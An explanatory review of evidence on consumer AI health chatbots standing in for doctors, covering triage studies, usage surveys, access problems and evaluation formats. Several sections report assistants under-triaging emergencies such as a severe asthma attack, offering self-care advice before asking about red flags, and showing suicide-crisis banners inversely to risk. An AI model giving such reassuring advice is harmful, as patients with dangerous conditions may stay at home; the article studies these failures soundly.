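# AI assistants in place of specialist consultation: the risks to patients and the evidence

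## What a specialist consultation does and how AI assistants came to stand in for it

A specialist consultation is an appointment with a doctor trained in one branch of medicine, such as cardiology or dermatology. In many countries, patients first see a generalist, usually a family doctor, who handles most problems and refers the rest to specialists. Many people now take questions they would have asked either doctor to a general AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. During 2026, several technology companies also released consumer health assistants, which are versions of such chatbots for the public to use for health questions. How far an assistant can stand in for a doctor depends on what the doctor contributes, much of which involves more than conversation.

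### From first symptom to follow-up

Suppose a 62-year-old man has felt tired for two months and now gets out of breath on the stairs. His generalist first asks him questions, several about things he would not have mentioned, such as whether he has lost weight, whether his stools have turned black, and what he takes for his bad knee (ibuprofen, most days). The doctor uses his answers to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list, usually ranked, of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For this man, it might include heart failure, lung disease, anaemia and depression.

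Doctors rely heavily on questions to make a diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites studies published between 1975 and 2000 for an estimate that the patient's history alone provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. Because a history consists of words, taking one is the part of a doctor's job that a chatbot has the best chance of doing. But a patient typing into a chatbot has to guess what matters, without a doctor to choose the questions.

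Next the doctor listens to his heart and lungs, presses on his abdomen, checks the colour of his inner eyelids and orders blood tests. His haemoglobin and iron are low. In a man of his age that is a red flag, a symptom or finding that points to a dangerous condition and calls for prompt examination. He may be bleeding slowly from the gut, possibly because of bowel cancer or a stomach ulcer caused by the ibuprofen. He has no pain and has noticed nothing, so further questions would not establish the cause.

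The next step is a referral, in which one clinician sends a patient to another, usually a specialist. The referral letter includes the patient's history, his results and a judgement of how soon the specialist should see him. For some problems the generalist can instead send an electronic consultation, a written question that the specialist answers from the patient's record without a visit. But this patient needs someone to look inside his bowel. The gastroenterologist repeats some of the questions, asks narrower ones, and passes a camera through the colon, taking a tissue sample from anything suspicious. If the camera finds nothing, deciding where to look next and when to stop requires a specialist's judgement.

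The doctors also take responsibility for the outcome. Whoever orders a test has to read the result and act on it, and a patient they fail can complain to a regulator or sue. Before the patient goes home, they give him a plan. He should go to an emergency department the same day if he faints, has chest pain or passes black stools, and otherwise come back on a set date. The return visit gives the doctor a chance to catch a wrong first diagnosis.

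At each stage the doctors perform triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin describes a study in which physicians classified cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case requires, as the generalist would have done by telling this man to rest for a month. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than required, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department. Escalation means passing a patient on to a clinician or an emergency service when the case calls for it. To measure such decisions, researchers often give doctors or AI systems vignettes, which are short written patient cases. A vignette usually states the facts that matter, including those a real patient might leave out,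 such as the ibuprofen.

### Four degrees of replacement

An AI assistant can take over a small part of this path or nearly all of it. In its smallest role it explains information, as when the man pastes in his blood results and asks what "ferritin" is. It can prepare him for a visit by summarising his history or drawing up questions for the gastroenterologist. It can advise him under supervision, with a doctor or nurse checking the proposed diagnosis or treatment before he acts on it. It can also advise, and even prescribe, with no clinician involved.

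The safety concern is unsupervised use, in which a patient acts on the AI's advice without a clinician checking it first. Lin, a family physician, counts translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor among the low-stakes uses of a chatbot. A doctor still has a chance to catch errors in these uses. Lin also includes brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, which seems low-stakes only if the person then sees a clinician.

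Some unsupervised use is deliberate. Utah has approved pilots in which an AI handles certain prescriptions, and the federal government is funding a more ambitious project. According to *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026), the US health research agency ARPA-H selected teams in June 2026 for a three-year programme called ADVOCATE. The teams are to build an autonomous AI agent that gives people with cardiovascular disease specialty care around the clock, and to get it authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices.

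Most unsupervised use probably happens without such a plan. Suppose the tired man asks a chatbot about his symptoms on a Sunday evening, reads that stress and poor fitness are common causes, and cancels Monday's appointment. He has then replaced the consultation with what the company offered as an explanation.

### From symptom checkers to ChatGPT Health

Patients were managing their health without doctors long before chatbots. Lin, citing a 2025 editorial by the physician Joel Selanikio, traces the habit to over-the-counter drugs and search engines. Breda and colleagues cite evidence that a rise in searches for a symptom predicts a fall in outpatient visits for that symptom. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if some people search online instead of seeing a doctor.

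Instead of searching, users of online symptom checkers enter their symptoms, answer some questions and get a list of possible diagnoses, often with triage advice. Breda and colleagues, drawing on evaluations from 2015 to 2023, put the checkers' diagnostic accuracy at only 20 to 40%.

Language models do far better than the old symptom checkers on vignettes, where, according to the same researchers, they match or beat clinicians. They also accept plain sentences in any order. But most consumer chatbots, unlike the old checkers, let the user lead the interview by default.

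Breda and colleagues at Google measured how much more accurate an AI assistant's diagnoses are when it interviews the user. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an experimental agent built on Google's Gemini. One version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with little instruction beyond keeping to health, let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard history questions taught in medical training or questions the model chose. An answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average, with no statistically significant difference between the standard questions and the model's own. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis,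 and nobody checked those reports against medical records. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model by now, and newer ones may ask more questions without being told to.

Companies introduced their consumer health assistants midway through that study. On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. A small group from a waiting list got access first. Anthropic unveiled Claude for Healthcare the same week, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 March, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) presented Microsoft's version in *Introducing Copilot Health*. The product combines health records, laboratory results and data from wearable devices. Microsoft has since opened a preview to adults in the US who subscribe to Microsoft 365.

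OpenAI found that even among people with access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. So when it began opening the feature to all US adults on 23 July, including those with free accounts, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The models had also changed. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) names GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Older results should therefore be cited with their dates. For example, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the earlier product and reported in February that it had under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in a set of vignettes. OpenAI considers that test unlike typical use, according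 to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

Apple is the newest entrant and has framed its chatbot as research. Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that the company launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study on 15 November and plans to recruit 200,000 people in the US. The app gives answers with links to peer-reviewed sources, using technology from OpenEvidence, whose own AI tool is for health professionals. Apple wants to learn whether people trust and understand the answers and whether the answers help them deal with their doctors, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

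### What the companies promise, and how many people ask

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe their assistants as a supplement to doctors. In January OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and offered it for understanding test results, preparing for appointments, planning diet and exercise, and weighing up insurance. In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and does not replace medical professionals, and encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. That announcement did not include the January statement about diagnosis and treatment.

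Microsoft likewise says Copilot Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet its help page, *About Copilot Health*, includes example questions about what your symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for. A doctor would call the answers a differential diagnosis and triage. Gross and colleagues also present Copilot Health as a step towards "medical superintelligence", which would add "the depth of a specialist" to a general physician's range, though they promise to release such features only after rigorous clinical evaluation.

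OpenAI's count of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from over 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July. Microsoft reports over 50 million health questions a day, but *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, makes clear that this total covers the search engine Bing as well as Copilot. The two totals can't be compared directly because one counts people and the other counts questions, and neither separates questions about symptoms such as chest pain from questions about nutrition.

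Tolmachev and colleagues used software to sort more than half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. About 40% of the questions sought general information on symptoms, conditions and treatments. In nearly one conversation in five, people described their own symptoms, wanted help with their own test results or were managing their own illness. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may phrase a private worry as a general question. One in seven of the conversations about symptoms and managing conditions was on behalf of somebody else, often a child or an ageing parent, so the assistant received the patient's details second-hand.

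Symptom questions took up a larger share at night. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the US, shows a similar pattern. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, and its share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few family doctors are at work.

A representative survey is a better guide to the US population than data from volunteers and Copilot users, who may not resemble everyone else. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, including speed and low cost. The share falls from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. Many people want explanations,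 with 22% of all adults using chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand laboratory results. But 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That 15% presumably includes some people who went, perhaps sooner than they would have otherwise, but the figure does not separate them from those who stayed at home.

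## The argument that replacement causes harm, and the argument from lack of access

A person who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and then stays at home, may have avoided an unnecessary visit or missed one they needed. Critics of AI assistants worry about the missed visits. Defenders reply that many people could not have seen a doctor anyway. The two sides disagree mainly about what the person would have done without the chatbot.

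### Five premises

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are not yet safe for autonomous triage of new patients, with little or no clinician involvement. In general form, the safety argument has five premises, most of which they defend:

1. Patients give incomplete histories, often leaving out an important detail because they do not know it is important.
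2. An assistant that does not ask for a missing red flag answers only the case the patient described.
3. A missed emergency costs far more than a needless visit.
4. When no clinician follows the assistant, nobody catches its error.
5. The patient cannot judge whether the answer is sound.

If all five hold, some people with dangerous conditions will get reassuring advice, believe it and stay at home.

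Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that it began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, that it peaked within seconds or that it was the worst of her life. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The tool interprets what she typed correctly but does not ask about them. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, includes the haemorrhage only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

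Parts of the argument need no experiment. If an assistant isn't told how the headache began, its answer can't take that into account. Unsupervised use means, by definition, that no clinician checks the advice first. A patient would already have to know much of the answer to notice that the assistant had failed to ask about the onset. Evidence is needed to establish how often patients omit the decisive fact, how often assistants fail to ask for it, how often a clinician would have caught the mistake, and how many people act on what they read.

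The claim that a missed diagnosis is worse than an unnecessary referral is partly a value judgement, though few people would dispute it for a brain haemorrhage. Sivanathan and colleagues consider missing a haemorrhage orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. If, to use an invented number, it is 200 times as bad, then someone with a 1% chance of a haemorrhage should go to hospital, even though there is a 99% chance that the cause is harmless. An assistant that told every such patient "probably a tension headache, stay at home" would be giving them all bad advice, even though its diagnosis would be right for 99 in 100 of them.

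Sivanathan and colleagues list crowded emergency departments, chains of further tests and alarm fatigue as harms of over-triage, and they would not accept an assistant that dealt with uncertainty by referring everyone. A needless visit can also leave an uninsured patient with a large bill, and the patient may then hesitate to seek care the next time.

### Whether assistants ask

Sivanathan and colleagues trace the missing question to how companies train language models. Developers first train a model to continue text with the most probable words, then tune it towards answers that people prefer. They argue that neither stage trains the model to treat some mistakes as far worse than others. They cite Auger and Scott's test of language models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the history was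 only 20% complete, they recognised that they could not yet decide in just 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and their differential diagnoses did not widen.

Training may explain why models do this by default, but developers can change the default. In the study by Breda and colleagues, the agents that interviewed Fitbit users diagnosed more accurately than the one that let users lead. Sivanathan and colleagues cite that result alongside a 2024 study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They conclude that the questions need a deliberate structure. Designing one is hard, because an assistant that always picks the single most informative question can miss a danger that only several answers together would reveal.

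*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the opening exchange between patient and model. Evaluations often start from a case that a clinician has already put in order, whereas a patient may start with "leg sore maybe pulled it". The researchers call this difference the preformulation gap. They wrote four cases, each opening with a vague message and adding detail in later ones. In July 2026 they ran each case on OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model received each case once with only the patient's messages and once with a short added instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, to correct risky plans, and to write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician.

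Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the sore leg, this advice included rest, ice and painkillers, but the patient had one swollen calf after a long journey and was taking hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

The models still did not always ask the right questions. In another case, a patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Hua and colleagues reran this case with another AI playing the patient and giving clinical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the leg case,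 the long car ride came up in all six runs. An assistant connected to the patient's medical records might have known about the diabetes, though probably not about the skipped injection.

Some of the results favour the assistants. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, every model identified the danger and advised more urgent care. All three models responded to the message "chest hurt" with questions and emergency warnings, even without the instruction. The final advice was usually cautious, and one model was too alarmist, warning a patient with a stomach ache of a heart attack in emergency terms before the patient had said where the pain was or how bad it was. The study used four cases and ran each combination once, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. The researchers also did not give the same messages to doctors.

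Hua and colleagues also worry that a patient may stop reading early. When they typed the vomiting message into ChatGPT itself, running GPT-5.5 Instant, it did ask about major medical conditions, but only at the end, after the possible causes, the advice on fluids and bland food, and a list of warning signs.

### Who would catch the error

Clinicians who review an AI's advice do not always catch its mistakes. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in 16 Kenyan clinics. When the AI made harmful recommendations, clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of cases, although a later review found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

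Some authors go further and argue that having doctors check the AI will make care worse. In August 2026 the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and their co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be adding an error.

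The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors correct half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct answers. If the AI errs in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, the doctors remove 500 errors and add 90. If it errs in only 100, they remove 50 and add 99.

It is unclear which of these is closer to medicine today. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies behind the JAMA article did not involve real-world care, and Emanuel agrees that too few studies have. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points out that better performance on a task need not make patients healthier. In a Kenyan trial he cites, AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that people with chest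 pain want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Two of the article's authors in JAMA have a financial interest. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

The JAMA article predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030. That has little bearing on a patient using a consumer chatbot alone in 2026, whose only check on its answers may be their own judgement. In a poll of 1,343 US adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers. This is weak evidence that the answers were right, since the woman with the headache might well have been satisfied too.

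In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, suggests a check that needs no appointment. Medical practices would offer their own AI assistant, and someone would read the overnight conversations the next day, much as emergency department nurses review discharges. The practice would call any patient who had described something alarming. This would catch some emergencies but come too late for others.

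### What the 66 of 80 shows

Both sides can cite a British study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Physicians in a medical outpatient clinic recorded a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history, and again after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the one finally accepted. In 66 of 80 new patients (82.5%), the physician had reached the accepted diagnosis by the end of the history. The examination was useful in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven. A repeat of the study in India, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), found a similar figure of about 79%.

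This is encouraging for defenders of AI assistants, because a chatbot can take a patient's history at any hour. If about four in five diagnoses depend on the history alone, a chatbot's inability to examine patients or run laboratory tests matters less than it might seem.

But in the study, doctors took the patients' histories. All of the patients had already seen a generalist, who, according to *A is for aphorism*, an Australian article on medical sayings, had screened and worked up the case. In 37 patients the final diagnosis matched the generalist's, so the article suggests that the lesson could equally have been "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter". In 13 others, the clinic physician decided that the generalist's diagnosis was wrong after taking a new history.

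The study also leaves out the cases central to the safety argument. Hampton and colleagues studied relatively non-urgent complaints, warned against applying the result elsewhere, and noted that physical signs may be crucial in an emergency. Even in this group, two patients had myeloma, a blood cancer, which only laboratory tests revealed. After taking the history, the physicians were also worse at predicting how the patient would be managed (sent home, treated, admitted or referred on) than at diagnosis. They predicted management, which is closer to triage, correctly in only 60 of the 80 cases.

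### The argument from lack of access

Defenders of AI assistants compare them with the care patients can actually get. In Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical results*, Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, argues that the alternative may be no care, and that AI advice is "better than nothing."

Waits in the US are long and getting longer. For AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025), researchers asked 1,391 doctors' offices in 15 large cities for the first appointment open to a new patient. The average wait was 31 days, up from 26 in 2022 and 21 in 2004. It was about 42 days for an obstetrician-gynaecologist, 40 for a gastroenterologist, 37 for a dermatologist, 33 for a cardiologist and 12 for an orthopaedic surgeon. The average wait for a family doctor was 23.5 days. City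 averages ranged from 13 days in Atlanta to 67 in Boston, and one dermatologist in Portland had no opening for 291 days.

The gastroenterology callers asked for a consultation before a colonoscopy, which is roughly what the tired man with low iron needs. An urgent referral might get him seen sooner, since the callers gave only non-urgent reasons. AMN Healthcare is also a staffing company, so it has an interest in showing that doctors are scarce.

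Patients may also be unable to pay. Only 53% of the offices accepted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and only 26% of dermatologists' offices did. Nearly half of working-age adults struggled to afford healthcare in 2025, according to research by the Urban Institute and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation cited by TechTarget.

The survey did not cover rural areas, where patients may also have to travel far to see any specialist. KevinMD's *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026) describes *New York Times* interviews with dozens of Americans who used chatbots to make up for care they could not reach or afford, including a writer in rural Virginia. Patients who live near a hospital may still have to wait, and Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’* reports that waiting lists in some specialties run to years.

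These obstacles explain only part of the demand. Among people in KFF's poll who had used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, so at least 63% gave neither as a major reason. The most common major reason, at 65%, was wanting quick information. But access matters much more to some groups. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment, and among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. In a Gallup survey reported by PBS, about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours.

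Long specialist waits justify using AI for chronic and puzzling complaints better than for emergencies. Someone with a sudden, severe headache does not need to wait 31 days, because emergency departments take patients without an appointment, though the likely bill may keep them away. A person who does face a long wait can use a chatbot in the meantime and still keep the appointment. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. The poll does not show how many of the rest needed to see a provider, or would have seen one if they had not used AI.

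### How often doctors are wrong

The access argument also holds that the doctor a patient finally sees may be wrong. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* gives an estimate that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. Rates vary with the setting. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect 5% of US adults in outpatient care, or about 12 million people a year. Among hospital patients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 cases, or 15%. Forty-three of those 52 patients came to some harm, which was major for five.

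Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error* describes the research behind the most quoted figure, that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. The number is large partly because Americans see doctors so often. KEYT's *Diagnostic errors linked to nearly 800,000 deaths or cases of permanent disability* reports that the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis after any one visit is below 0.1%.

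All of these are rough estimates. *Framing diagnostic error* cites a rate of 5.7% for US emergency department visits, or about 7 million patients a year. But *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that a federal report's estimate of 7.4 million is based on four small studies, none done in the US. Emanuel, who thinks doctors err often, concedes that nobody knows exactly how often.

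The doctors' 15% is not comparable with the 52% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The first figure covers wrong or late diagnoses across all kinds of illness, while the second covers only advice on how soon to seek care in written emergency cases. A fair comparison would test doctors and assistants on the same patients and count the same mistakes.

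### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 10,000 people develop a new symptom and 200 of them (2%) have an emergency. An AI assistant under-triages 10% of emergencies, and clinicians under-triage 5%. Without advice, 40% of people with an emergency stay at home. An emergency counts as missed if the person stays at home. The table shows the results if everyone follows the advice, and if half follow it and the rest act as they would have without it.

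| Source of advice | Missed if everyone follows it | Missed if half follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 | 45 |
| AI assistant | 20 | 50 |
| None | 80 | 80 |

Whether the assistant is safe enough depends on what it is compared with. If everyone follows the advice they are given, the assistant misses 20 emergencies, compared with 10 missed by clinicians and 80 missed when people get no advice. Using the assistant therefore harms people who would otherwise have seen a clinician, but greatly benefits people who would have seen nobody.

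When only half of people follow the advice, the assistant and the clinician have nearly the same number of missed emergencies, because most of these involve people who ignored good advice. But patients may not trust the two equally. If 90% followed clinicians' advice and 50% followed the assistant's, there would be 17 missed emergencies with clinicians and 50 with the assistant.

People may also find it easier to follow reassurance than a warning. Suppose that all 20 of the people whom the assistant wrongly reassures stay at home. If all 180 of those it correctly warns ignored the warning and did what they would have done anyway, 40% of them, or 72, would stay at home too. That makes 92 missed emergencies, which is worse than no advice. The assistant does better than no advice only if more than one in six people follow its warnings.

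Some real users would otherwise have seen a clinician, and others would have had no advice. If the 200 are split evenly between these groups, then without the assistant the first group has 5 missed emergencies and the second has 40. If everyone switches to the assistant and follows it, each group has 10. The total falls from 45 to 20, but five more people in the first group miss the care they needed. If the first group had kept seeing clinicians and only the second had used the assistant, the total would have been 15.

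The result is most sensitive to the share of people with emergencies who stay at home without advice, which is 40% here. If that share were 8%, only 16 emergencies would be missed without advice, compared with 20 with the assistant, so the assistant would be worse than no advice.

The assistant would also affect the 9,800 people without an emergency. Suppose 10% of them would go to hospital without any advice, but the assistant told 30% to go. If everyone followed its advice, it would cause 1,960 needless visits, or about 33 for each extra emergency it caught. Most people would probably accept that for a brain haemorrhage, but patients who turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a doctor would be paying for some of those visits.

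## Tests of triage advice on written cases

The worked example assumed that an AI assistant under-triages 10% of emergencies. To measure the real rate, researchers compare an assistant's advice on written cases with the level of urgency that doctors chose. The best-known result, a 52% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health, comes from a careful experiment but is based on only two patients' stories. When other researchers gave the same stories to newer models, the under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the case was worded and how the models had to answer.

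### The ChatGPT Health test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January. The product had launched only days earlier and was then running on a model called gpt-5-mini. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

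They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the vignette mentioned an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance or a lack of transport, and whether it included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious. The researchers put each variant to ChatGPT Health once, in a new conversation, and collected 960 responses.

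Three physicians on the team had independently set the right level of urgency for each vignette, using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for 30 vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg. The table shows how ChatGPT Health did on the 30 vignettes with one accepted level.

| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
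|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than needed, mostly a routine appointment, but it never sent these patients to an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than needed, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

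The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients, each presented once with objective findings and once without. One is a 36-year-old man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who has diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the man with asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the man with diabetes in 5 of 32. The 52% under-triage rate averages these two very different results, so a third patient could have changed it a great deal.

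Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It missed none of them in 128 responses. Including these responses would have lowered the rate of missed emergencies from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people with emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the cases to match the emergencies that users have.

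In the explanations that came with its answers, ChatGPT Health described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, then played it down because he was "still speaking in full sentences". Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool had trouble with complicated cases that had an "element of time". A stroke is plainly an emergency from the first message, whereas the danger for this man was that his condition would get worse.

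Including objective findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing false alarms. It over-triaged in 95% of its responses to non-urgent cases without these findings, compared with 34% with them. For a patient with a sore throat, it advised staying at home in every variant of the case that included a negative strep test, but advised seeing a doctor within 48 hours in most variants that did not. Few people have such results when they first fall ill.

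The findings did not help in emergencies. All five misses of the man with diabetes came in the version with laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health treated his normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Four of the five were in variants describing him as Black. Race made no statistically significant difference over the whole test, but the numbers were small. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

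The misleading remarks clearly affected advice on the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels. ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Some remarks were falsely alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 responses that shifted after a remark, the advice was still within the range the physicians accepted. So relatives who played down symptoms could sway ChatGPT Health, but in this test they seldom led it to give unsafe advice. Its general tendency to choose less urgent care may matter more. When the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours, it chose the doctor 73% of the time.

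Ramaswamy and colleagues think the erratic suicide warnings may be the most serious failure they found. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

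The researchers then widened this part of the test to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for four of them, including only one of the six that described someone with a method in mind. A person who has thought about how to do it is usually in more danger, so, as Nadkarni puts it in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". ChatGPT Health did tell the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in every response, which the physicians had accepted as one of two reasonable answers, but it gave him the number of a crisis line only when his blood tests were left out.

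### The same cases in other formats

According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, OpenAI said the test was unlike typical use because the company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which people add context through follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real users, because their vignettes were clearer and more complete than what patients write. They repeated this argument after OpenAI's reply, Digital Health Insights reports.

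Their argument is sound only if an assistant cannot find out what a patient has left out by asking questions, and the test did not let it ask any. Each prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to explain its choice in at most 150 words, to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first, and to give its confidence as a percentage.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the 52% came from this format. ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

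They started with 17 cases of their own, including one of asthma that shows the effect of format most clearly. They gave five models the same facts about the asthma patient and changed only the format of the answer. Each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

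Changing the form of the answer from a letter to free text raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the asthma case from 0% to 100%. Anyone who saw only its letter answers would have concluded that it could not recognise a dangerous asthma attack. Across all 17 cases the difference was much smaller, with accuracy averaging 63.6% under the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with ordinary messages and free-text answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took this to mean that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

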